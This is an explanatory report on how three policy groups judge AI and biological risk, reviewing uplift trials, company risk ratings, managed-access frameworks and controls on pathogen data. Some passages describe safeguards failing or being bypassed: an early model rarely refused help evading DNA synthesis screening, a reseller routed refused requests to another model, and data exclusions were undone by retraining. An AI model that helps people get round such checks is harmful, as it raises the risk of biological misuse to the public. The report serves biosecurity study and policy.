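# How NTI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience Judge AI and Biological Risk

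## Who are the three groups, and how is a chatbot's help to an attacker measured?

Artificial intelligence now helps biologists read genomes, plan experiments and design proteins, and it could in principle also help someone who wants to cause disease on purpose. Specialists call the overlap of AI and the life sciences AIxBio. Debate about it covers both chatbots and biological AI tools. A chatbot, or large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a general-purpose AI model that is trained mainly on text and answers questions in ordinary language. A biological AI tool is a specialised model trained on biological data such as DNA or protein sequences. Researchers use these tools to predict how a protein will behave or to design a new one.

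The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (CHS) and Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) are three policy groups that have shaped much of the debate over the biological risk from AI.

### The three groups

NTI is a non-profit organisation in Washington. The media owner Ted Turner and the former US senator Sam Nunn founded it in 2001 to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons, and it soon took on biological threats as well. It advises governments and international bodies, often by getting officials, scientists and companies to agree on a common standard. Before AI became prominent, NTI's biology programme was best known for the Global Health Security Index, a ranking of 195 countries by epidemic readiness that it produced with CHS in 2019. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin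 Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has been a large funder of the biology programme.

CHS belongs to Johns Hopkins University's school of public health in Baltimore. D. A. Henderson, the physician who led the World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox, founded it in 1998. Its researchers mainly advise the US government. They became known for exercises in which current and former officials act out a crisis. Dark Winter, in 2001, simulated a biological attack on American cities, and Event 201, in October 2019, simulated a coronavirus pandemic a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic. Open Philanthropy gave the center $16 million in 2017 and has supported it since.

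CLTR is a think tank in London, much younger and smaller than the other two. It advises the British government on extreme risks, chiefly from AI and biology. Its 2021 report *Future Proof* urged ministers to prepare for such risks, including biological ones. Its donors include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. All three groups rely on philanthropists who worry about catastrophes more than most donors do. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be, though that is no reason to dismiss them.

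### The threats and the barriers

Most epidemics start naturally, when a pathogen passes from animals to people or an old disease returns. In a laboratory accident, researchers with lawful aims let a pathogen escape. State weapons programmes are deliberate and have money, buildings and trained staff. The debate about chatbots is mostly about individuals and small groups, who usually have none of these resources.

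In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) reviewed past attempts to develop and use biological weapons, many of which failed, to see where AI might have made a difference. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they did not store well and could have harmed its own troops. Iraq never used its weapons, and the need to coordinate large teams in secret held back both the Iraqi and the Soviet programmes. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, failed even though a virologist with a doctorate led its biological work. Sandbrink suggests this was partly because the cult lacked the explanations and troubleshooting that a chatbot might supply.

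Much of what such groups lacked was tacit knowledge, meaning practical laboratory skill that is learned by doing and is hard to pass on in writing. Sandbrink distinguishes three kinds. AI may remain largely unable to provide muscle memory, such as a steady hand with a pipette. A good AI assistant could supply the unwritten adjustments that make a procedure work, because they can be put into words. It could also supply know-how that is spread across a team of different specialists, since a single chatbot can combine it.

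Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), who work at SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, think people overrate this barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they say a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but learning to diagnose faults that no manual describes takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only foundational skills, so inexperience is not a reliable safeguard. They point to the 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, who enter the biology competition iGEM each year. However, most of those students have teachers and working laboratories, which a lone attacker would not have.

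Besides skill, an attacker working from a digital design needs physical DNA. In DNA synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check what is being ordered and by whom. Leading firms did this voluntarily in 2023. Sandbrink wanted governments to make it compulsory, and thought it a particularly effective safeguard because it works whichever kind of AI the customer has used.

### More attackers, or worse attacks

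Sandbrink's main contribution was to separate the dangers of chatbots from those of biological AI tools. Chatbots may increase the number of people able to cause harm, because they gather scattered knowledge, explain it at the reader's level and bring up things the reader did not know to ask about. Experts already know most of what chatbots pass on. Biological AI tools may make the worst possible harm more severe. They might help skilled users create an agent worse than anything nature has produced, or one predictable enough to make biological weapons attractive to states again. They could also weaken DNA synthesis screening. In 2023 screening worked largely by comparing orders with known dangerous sequences, and a newly designed sequence may resemble none of them.

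If both kinds of system improve together, more people could reach a higher ceiling. Sandbrink expected the line between them to blur, with chatbots operating the specialised tools for users or eventually surpassing them at design. Biological AI tools might also help less skilled people if their designs began to work without repeated laboratory testing. In 2023 Sandbrink called the risks "still largely speculative" and asked for studies that compared AI with the internet. Researchers have since run several such studies on chatbots.

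### Written tests

Those studies measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the resources already available, such as the internet. A chatbot that gives a correct and alarming answer provides no uplift if a search engine gives the same answer in a minute.

The cheapest method is to give the model an exam. The best-known one, the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas. That model was OpenAI's o3, and it beat 94% of the experts, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except a colleague or a chatbot.

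A high score of this kind shows what a model can do when an expert has written the question. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) raise both points in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* and add that no written test measures hands-on work.

Testing people as they use the model deals with part of this. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, including the virology test, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had only the internet, and others also had mid-2025 chatbots. Those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also taken four of the sets without AI, and the novices with chatbots did better than the experts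 on three of them. The chatbots alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not using them to full effect.

The effect is so large that it would take a serious flaw in the study to explain it away. But only ten people did the written and multiple-choice sets, alternating between working with and without chatbots, and everyone knew which condition they were in. All the tasks were also done at a desk, so the study didn't test laboratory work.

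### Planning exercises

In a planning exercise, volunteers play the attacker and write a plan, which specialists then mark. In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, published the first well-known exercise with a control group. It randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were (p = 0.64). With so few teams, RAND could have missed a moderate effect, and the chatbots' refusals hindered some teams. The chatbots dated from the summer of 2023 and are now several generations old, so the result is a historical baseline.

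*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest controlled trial of 2026, which used the same basic design on a much larger scale. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. The team, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, reports testing an unreleased model with 527 people, though its table of groups adds up to 531. The biology part had 139 participants, each with at least one college course in the subject but no degree in it. One group planned with internet search only. A second had the model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second, so the researchers could separate the model's help in writing a plan from its help in improving one. At least four experts graded each plan without knowing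 whether the model had been used.

The researchers had decided in advance to call uplift "material" only if the gain on at least one measure was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Biology did not meet that standard and showed the least uplift of the four fields. Experts judged the model's instruction expert-level in 19% of the biology cases, compared with 69% in chemistry. For biology plans written or revised with the model, the expert panels' lowest average estimates were a 7% chance of delivering a weapon and a 2.6% chance of mass casualties.

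The standard for counting a model as harmful is demanding, because a model that helped people start a plan but not improve one would pass as harmless. But the model did meet it in the radiological field, and Amazon then added safeguards and retested. So the biology result is real evidence about that model and those novices. It doesn't carry over to a stronger model, and the study deliberately left out people with more training. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have happened.

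Smaller exercises can mislead even when they are run carefully. Before releasing a model called Beam, its developers had 20 people plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3. The mean scores were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes a large outlier and no statistical significance, and concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The exercise can't support that conclusion because it had no comparison group that had only the internet to work with. It could at most suggest which of the two models helped more.

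### A trial in the laboratory

Finding out whether a chatbot can make up for missing laboratory skill requires putting beginners in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues ran the largest trial of this kind in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless, and nobody gave them a procedure or told them which materials to pick.

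Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) finished the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The chatbot group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. It also got further through the intermediate steps at 21 of the 22 points tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterward, their best estimate was that a chatbot makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

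This trial doesn't prove that chatbots are no help in the laboratory, though people have quoted it as proof. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The result does make a very large effect unlikely, at least for the models and participants tested. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and the materials, and treated the steps as separate tasks, which made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker.

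In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and chat records to find out why the chatbots had helped so little. They looked at a task that begins with choosing DNA pieces, a step that requires no lab work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the chatbot group as choosing correctly, but only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with the roughly 21% implied by the original count. Bad advice therefore explains some of the failures that had looked like poor lab skills, and they report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

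This is a good reason to expect a bigger effect if someone repeats the trial with current models. But tacit knowledge could still matter a lot, because 17 of the 29 had the right plan and failed anyway, and the people who chose well may have been more capable to begin with.

Even a precise measurement of uplift would not be enough to determine risk, which also depends on how many people want to do harm and what other obstacles they face. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift.

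### How the laboratories rate their latest models

The leading AI companies assign each new model a level of biological risk without waiting for conclusive results from trials like these. They publish their reasons in a document called a system card.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 and rates both High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Under the company's 2025 framework, High means that a model could give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Critical, the level above, means that a model could help an expert create a dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without human involvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for the two levels. Some of the newer tests go well beyond exam questions.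 Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out by itself.

SecureBio tested Astra before its release and found mixed changes from earlier models, with no distinct jump in biological capability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) described a more worrying problem with guardrails, the measures that limit misuse of a model. With the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading DNA synthesis screening. OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it, and versions with the full safeguards had refused such requests throughout testing.

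Anthropic uses two levels of its own. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, the company judged that the model had reached CB-1, the level at which it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It had not reached CB-2, the level at which it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic held that judgement "with some uncertainty". The two levels closely follow Sandbrink's division, but Anthropic tests its own chatbot for the danger he had associated mainly with biological AI tools.

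Version 5.2 followed in November and also stayed below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed it. He quotes passages from an exercise in which specialists spent up to 16 hours on a research problem with the model's help. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

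A CB-1 or High rating can be consistent with trials that found no significant uplift in planning or laboratory work. The laboratory trial used models more than a year older, Amazon tested a different model, and a company deciding on safeguards has reason to act before uplift is proven. Anthropic has responded by releasing one model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong biological guardrails, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. Policy groups call this managed access, which means giving a model or dataset only to users who have been checked, with stricter checks for riskier capabilities.

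## How does NTI weigh chatbots against specialised biological tools?

NTI set out its position in October 2023 in *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023), and most of its later work on AI follows from that report. The report treats chatbots and biological AI tools as separate problems. It adopts Sandbrink's distinction between chatbots, which could increase the number of attackers, and biological tools, which could make attacks worse. It does not rank one danger above the other.

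### Whom the authors asked

Sarah Carter is a science policy consultant who once worked in the White House science office. Nicole Wheeler runs a research group at the University of Birmingham that applies machine learning to microbial genomes. Their co-authors were Jaime Yassif, who led NTI's biology programme, Christopher Isaac of NTI, and Sabrina Chwalek, a computer science student at Brown University. They interviewed more than 30 people and held an online workshop in August 2023 to discuss the early findings. Participants came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, RAND, several universities and the US government. Sandbrink and a researcher from CHS also took part.

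Carter and colleagues did not try to bring this group of experts to agreement. Most of the report describes what the experts thought, and the recommendations at the end are the authors' alone. The report says that "many", "several" or "a few" experts held a view but gives no numbers, so it is hard to tell how evenly they were split when they disagreed. People who work on biosecurity may also be more inclined than other biologists to see danger. The report is a careful record of informed opinion in mid-2023 and contains no measurements of uplift.

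### The disagreement about chatbots

Nearly all the experts thought a malicious person could use a chatbot to learn how to cause harm with biology. They disagreed about how much difference this would make.

The experts disagreed partly about how much a chatbot adds to what is already on the internet. Some thought it added very little to a search engine or a video of the laboratory work. Others pointed out that it quickly gathers scattered material and explains it to a newcomer. Several believed it could soon give someone with no background the understanding of an undergraduate or even a doctoral student. Academics who had tried harder questions were less impressed, and the chatbots of 2023 often invented facts that a beginner could not have recognised as false.

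The experts also disagreed about how much tacit knowledge an attacker needs once they have the information, and how much of it a chatbot can pass on. Many laboratory scientists expected an attacker to meet obstacles that only money, infrastructure and several kinds of expertise could overcome. Other experts thought chatbots might reduce the need for skill by suggesting why an experiment had failed, by programming laboratory robots or by pointing to firms that do experiments for hire, though nobody knew whether such a firm would accept the work.

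These two questions are separate. Someone could accept that chatbots far outdo a search engine and still not worry much, because most attackers don't lack information. Carter and colleagues come closest to a verdict in their summary, where they write that a person with little expertise could use a chatbot to learn about dangerous agents, but that "significant barriers would remain", including funding, infrastructure, materials and tacit knowledge.

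The experts also considered people with some training, such as a molecular biologist moving into a neighbouring field. This person already has laboratory skills and perhaps a laboratory, and can better tell a sound answer from an invented one. A chatbot would mostly save them time. Most controlled trials since then have recruited beginners, so evidence about this group is still limited.

### Biological AI tools and DNA orders

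Fewer people can use biological AI tools than chatbots, but some experts thought these tools were more likely to produce designs for biological agents more harmful than any found in nature. Their harmful uses are often similar to their intended ones. For example, a tool that can help a drug designer avoid dangerous effects in the body can also help someone look for them.

Experts familiar with the tools stressed their limits. Even in protein design, the most advanced area, they counted a tool as successful if 20 to 50 percent of its designs worked. Users had to test every design in a laboratory. Errors also multiply as a design grows, so a whole pathogen is far harder to design than a single protein. Carter and colleagues note that scientists had the COVID-19 virus's genome early in the pandemic but still could not predict from it how easily the virus would spread or how ill it would make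 people. Some experts therefore doubted that AI would soon design a wholly new agent and thought small changes to known agents were more realistic.

Many experts saw a nearer danger in redesigned proteins that could evade DNA synthesis screening, a risk Sandbrink had raised. They proposed screening orders by what a sequence would probably do, as well as by its resemblance to known threats. That requires a database of dangerous functions, which would be hazardous if it leaked, and the experts were unsure whether export-control law would let companies share it.

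Guardrails were also weaker for biological AI tools. Companies that offer chatbots usually keep the model on their own computers, where they can monitor requests and refuse some. Academic groups build most biological AI tools and release them in full, because journals and colleagues expect it. Anyone with a full copy can remove any guardrails. Many of the tools also need only modest computing power, so many experts doubted that restricting access to powerful computers would achieve much.

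Carter and colleagues discuss a further category, automated science, in which AI takes over one or more steps of research, from reading papers to running experiments. In 2009 a robot called Adam worked out the functions of yeast genes while people only restocked its supplies and removed its waste. But when they wrote, laboratory robots still struggled with thick liquids and mammalian cells, and few experts were worried about deliberate misuse. Those who were worried about it imagined a state weapons programme, or an AI system that could operate biological tools and hire a laboratory by itself.

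### Six recommendations

The authors recommended that governments, companies and scientists should:

1. Create an international "AI-Bio Forum" in which AI developers, biosecurity experts and officials develop guardrails together.
2. Make national regulation much quicker to adapt, and give experimental bodies an expiry date.
3. Apply existing guardrails more widely, including tests before release, refusals, access controls and ways for users to report hazards.
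4. Study guardrails whose value is uncertain, such as limits on access to biological AI tools, computing power and data.
5. Require DNA synthesis screening by law, improve it with AI, and extend customer checks to contract laboratories and other suppliers.
6. Invest far more in pandemic preparedness, including AI for early detection and faster vaccine development.

Carter and colleagues call this a layered defence. They expect each measure to make success less likely, but none to stop every attempt. Three measures that each stopped half of all attempts would together let through one in eight, provided they failed independently. In practice they may not, because a chatbot whose refusals fail might also help a customer get around DNA synthesis screening.

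The proposals on DNA orders and pandemic preparedness make sense whoever is right about chatbots. Screening DNA orders can catch someone who learned everything from textbooks, and early detection and vaccines also protect against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents. NTI's report nevertheless gives most of its space to guardrails on AI models, because NTI thinks new solutions are most urgently needed there.

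### The Forum and the Munich exercise

NTI carried out the first recommendation itself. It held the Forum's first meeting in 2024 and has since renamed it the AIxBio Global Forum. According to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, the Forum has more than 25 members, including people from Google DeepMind, RAND and institutions in China, India and Nigeria. One working group covers biological AI tools, and another covers forecasting, risk assessment and model testing.

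In 2025 more than 35 experts signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which NTI had prepared with the Forum. They included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Tom Inglesby of CHS and Cassidy Nelson of CLTR, all signing as individuals. The signers expected AI to make attacks easier and to raise the maximum harm an attack could cause. They thought that without better guardrails, AI could help someone design a pathogen worse than any in nature "within the next few years". The especially damaging case they describe involves a sophisticated attacker with biological AI tools. They also worried much more than the experts of 2023 about AI agents, programs that carry out long series of tasks on their own. Because four of the five people who wrote the 2023 report signed the statement, as did Sandbrink, it is evidence that their view had won wider support but not an independent check on it.

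In February 2025, NTI and the Munich Security Conference ran an exercise for senior officials in which an extremist group uses AI to engineer a virus. The fictional pandemic causes more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths. In *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, O'Prey and Teran conclude that such misuse is "a plausible near-term risk" and that existing security arrangements are not ready for it. They recommend funding for research on guardrails, national AI safety institutes, an international platform for sharing good practice, and more use of AI in biosecurity.

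An exercise like this can reveal that nobody knows which agency should act, but it can't show how likely the attack is, because its designers decided in advance that the attack would work and how many people would die. O'Prey and Teran report that technical and counter-terrorism experts found the scenario plausible. That judgement is useful, but it doesn't include a probability.

### Managed access

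NTI's most detailed proposal concerns biological AI tools. Its *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) called for a written framework for managed access, and Carter and Butchello published one in January 2026, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. They consulted developers, funders and biosecurity experts, and the foundation Sentinel Bio paid for the work.

The framework has four risk levels and two ways of giving access. A developer can hand over the full model or offer it through an application programming interface (API), which lets users send requests to a model that stays on the host's computers.

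| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through a monitored API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason |

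Above the lowest level, access through an API lowers the requirement by one step, because the host can watch for unusual use and keep the guardrails in place. The simplest check is an institutional email address. Stricter ones include a video call, evidence that the user belongs to the scientific community, and funding documents for the project. Even the strictest checks are less strict than those DNA companies use for their riskiest orders, because a biological AI tool supplies a design, not physical material.

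Developers place a tool on the scale by judging how much it could help with misuse, using categories from an index by CLTR and RAND Europe. A tool moves up if it was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything known, or works across many kinds of organism. Carter and Butchello expect few tools to reach the top levels. They also worry that checks will favour rich, established institutions over legitimate researchers in poorer countries. They argue that an API can help those researchers because using it requires less technical skill and no powerful computers.

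The framework is voluntary, and many developers lack the expertise to judge their own tools. Managed access also cannot withdraw what is already public or prevent others from rebuilding a restricted tool. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, notes that a comparable open-source model appeared six months after Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 3 and took a quarter of the computing power to train. Restricting access to AlphaFold 3 would therefore have delayed the spread of its abilities by about half a year.

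### What has changed since 2023

Nikki Teran, a consultant, wrote that survey for the Forum from interviews with 21 experts in late 2025. Her second survey, in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), followed in the spring. Readers can check the 2023 judgements against both surveys.

The low opinion of chatbots' technical knowledge has not lasted. In the winter scan, Teran cites the Virology Capabilities Test and the companies' warnings about novices. On desk-based tasks, trial results now support the experts who expected chatbots to add a good deal to what people can do with the internet alone. The argument about tacit knowledge is unresolved because the one large laboratory trial was inconclusive.

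The line between chatbots and biological AI tools has also blurred, as some of the experts predicted. Researchers can now tell a coding agent in plain language what they want, and the agent writes the software and runs the biological tool. Some experts told Teran that work to connect chatbots with biological tools had paused, possibly because Anthropic and OpenAI had become more cautious.

Much of what the experts said about the limits of biological AI tools still holds. Data remain scarce, and the models predict poorly when a case differs from their training examples. But work on whole genomes has progressed. One team used AI to generate 302 versions of a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 were viable. Teran's interviewees disagreed about whether such models were revolutionary or disappointing.

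Automated science deserves more attention than it received in 2023. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design and run 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory, though such laboratories can still do only certain kinds of work. Teran expects AI systems to design molecules, test them and learn from the results in a continuous cycle within two to five years. Teran thinks this may remove the need for laboratory skill, one of the main barriers in the 2023 report.

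The worry about DNA synthesis screening still seems justified, and American law has yet to address it. On 29 January 2026, Republican senator Tom Cotton and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), which would require DNA companies to screen orders and verify their customers. Both NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security welcomed it. However, Teran notes that analysts fear the bill relies on comparing orders with known sequences, a method that AI-designed proteins could defeat. The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee, and it appears to have gone no further. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

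### Better tests, and limits to judge them by

In the spring scan, Teran calls uplift trials "substantially more informative" than benchmarks, the standard written tests for AI models, because only trials show whether high scores turn into practical help for the people of concern.

Several experts also told Teran that the field has produced many test results without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. Without such a limit, companies cannot use a trial's result to decide whether to release a model, and governments cannot use it to decide whether to intervene. Somebody has to set the limit beforehand, ideally before knowing which products it would block, and at present each company sets its own.

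### Anthropic's five cases

Trials and benchmarks don't show whether anyone is trying to misuse AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides some evidence, describing five cases of people using Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Three cases involved viruses and two involved toxins or venoms. All the people were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. It banned the accounts and did not name the institutions or countries.

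The guardrails had mixed results. In one case they kept a researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In another, a platform that resold access to Claude used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse, and its operator returned within days of being banned. The work on toxins went ahead largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed its filters to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

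David Stiefel, a director in NTI's biology programme, responded the next day in NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*. He urged readers neither to dismiss the findings nor to overreact, and argued that the risks "remain manageable" because companies and governments are investing in safeguards. He was encouraged that Anthropic had detected and disrupted the activity.

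This is more reassuring than the cases justify, because Anthropic could report only what it had noticed, and one operator soon returned. Stiefel also writes of "clear evidence" that some people will try to misuse AI, a stronger claim than Anthropic makes about biology. The cases also raise a problem for managed access, since scientists with credible institutions and real grant applications might pass most of the checks in NTI's framework, although a host would at least know who they were.

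### Weapons and perception

In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* of 24 September, the day of a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Nathan Paxton argues that fear of a rival can give a state a strategic reason to want biological weapons. States need such a reason because the weapons are slow and unpredictable. American politicians and AI executives talk of keeping China away from the most powerful AI, while others warn that the same technology could end humanity. Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States intends to threaten them. Drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, Paxton adds that suspicion in one area tends to spread to others, including biological weapons. Each side's defensive steps then look aggressive to the other, and an arms race can begin even if AI has not made the weapons easier to build.

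Paxton offers no evidence that any government has reconsidered biological weapons for this reason. But most of NTI's proposals on AI would do little to reduce the risk Paxton describes. Refusals and identity checks cannot stop a government that trains its own models, so reducing this risk would depend on diplomacy between the two countries.

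## Why does the Johns Hopkins center put pandemic pathogens and biological data first?

Where NTI begins with the two kinds of AI, CHS starts from the outcome it most wants to prevent, a pandemic, and works back to the AI systems that could contribute to one. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* page names two harms that governance should cover "at a minimum":

- AI that greatly speeds up or simplifies the return of dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories.
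- AI that substantially helps someone create new variants of pathogens, or entirely new ones.

In both cases CHS means pathogens that could start a pandemic in people, animals or plants. Either kind of AI could contribute to either harm. Bringing back a known virus depends mostly on laboratory procedure, so a chatbot might help with it. Making a new one also requires design work, which biological AI tools are built to help with.

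### Scale against likelihood

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) puts pandemics first, and acknowledges that this departs from traditional laboratory safety, which focuses mainly on common accidents that harm few people. Toxins and germs that don't pass from person to person can harm large groups, but the harm is limited to the people exposed. A contagious pathogen keeps spreading, and the measures used to contain it also cause harm.

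An example with invented numbers shows how much this changes the priorities. Suppose AI creates a 1 in 100 chance each year of a poisoning that kills 200 people, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million. The poisoning is 100 times as likely, but its expected toll is 2 deaths a year (0.01 × 200), compared with 1,000 for the pandemic (0.0001 × 10,000,000). Someone who could run only one set of tests would test for the poisoning if they went by likelihood, but for the pandemic if they went by expected deaths. The pandemic would have the higher expected toll unless its probability fell below 1 in 5 million a year.

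That margin is also the approach's weak point, because nobody can tell a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 10 million chance when the event has never happened. Almost any scenario can therefore reach the top of the list if its imagined death toll is high enough. In Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), the bioweapons scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that governments need to understand what biological AI tools can do before regulating them. Jassi Pannu, the physician who leads much of CHS's work on AI, takes the opposite view in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Pannu points out that people keep failing to predict AI progress, and thinks we should guard against the worst case even without knowing when it might come.

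The two positions are compatible on testing, because people would need tests to understand the tools, but they conflict over rules that restrict scientists before good tests exist.

### Which capabilities to test

CHS researchers first made the case in June 2024. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) proposed testing whether a model substantially simplifies, speeds up or enables work that could start a pandemic, whatever the user intends. Testers had been asking whether a chatbot helps someone plan an attack. They thought this question was ambiguous, left out accidents, and made little sense for a model that works on DNA instead of words.

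They also did not treat RAND's planning exercise or a second small study as reassuring. In that second study, experts with GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures, but not by a statistically significant margin.

At that time there was little testing to build on. Pannu and colleagues reviewed what 12 AI developers had published by March 2024 and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI described their biological tests in detail. Six had published nothing, nor had any academic developer of biological AI tools. Testing every model for every possible misuse would be impossible and would hold back useful science, so they recommended "a scalpel rather than an ax". They also advised against building tests around lists of named pathogens. Although such lists make rules easy to follow, they would not include a newly designed pathogen.

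The May 2025 paper applied this approach to biological AI tools. It borrowed its categories from a 2024 US government policy on risky research. The first category covers nine kinds of result that call for a risk assessment, such as making a disease agent more harmful, more contagious or harder to treat. The second covers work on pathogens with pandemic potential, including enhancing one or recreating an eradicated one. Pannu and colleagues described what an AI model would have to do to produce each result, and recommended testing for the second category first. Only one of the capabilities they listed had been fully achieved and validated when they wrote.

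In tests of this kind, the surest way to learn whether a design works is to make it, but that could cause the accident the test is meant to help prevent. Pannu and colleagues therefore favour harmless substitutes that still measure the same ability. They also want developers to agree in advance on what score is unacceptable and what they will do if a model reaches it. Teran's interviewees later wanted the same.

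Pannu took these ideas to a House of Representatives subcommittee on 17 December 2025. Speaking in a personal capacity, Pannu (2025) made five recommendations in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*. Congress should give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, the authority to define which biological AI tools pose a risk to society. It should also fund CAISI to track chatbots, AI agents and automated laboratories. The White House science office should draw up controls for sensitive biological data. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which is revising its laboratory safety rules, should make them cover biological agents designed with AI. And Congress should require DNA synthesis screening.

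The last two would also reduce dangers that don't involve AI. Pannu complained that existing safety levels give too little weight to harm beyond the laboratory, so some pathogens that could cause a pandemic are assigned to the lower levels.

### Controlling the data

The proposal on data grew out of a failed safeguard. One academic group left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data for an open genome model. Pannu and colleagues noted in 2024 that other scientists undid this safeguard within weeks by giving the model a public set of viral data. A developer achieves little by leaving out data that anyone can download.

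CHS researchers and colleagues elsewhere set out their reasoning in the journal *Science* in February 2026. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. They argue that a model's abilities depend closely on its training data, and cite two models whose developers had excluded viral data. Both did worse on tasks involving viruses. When some of the researchers gave one of the models viral data, its predictions about human viruses improved.

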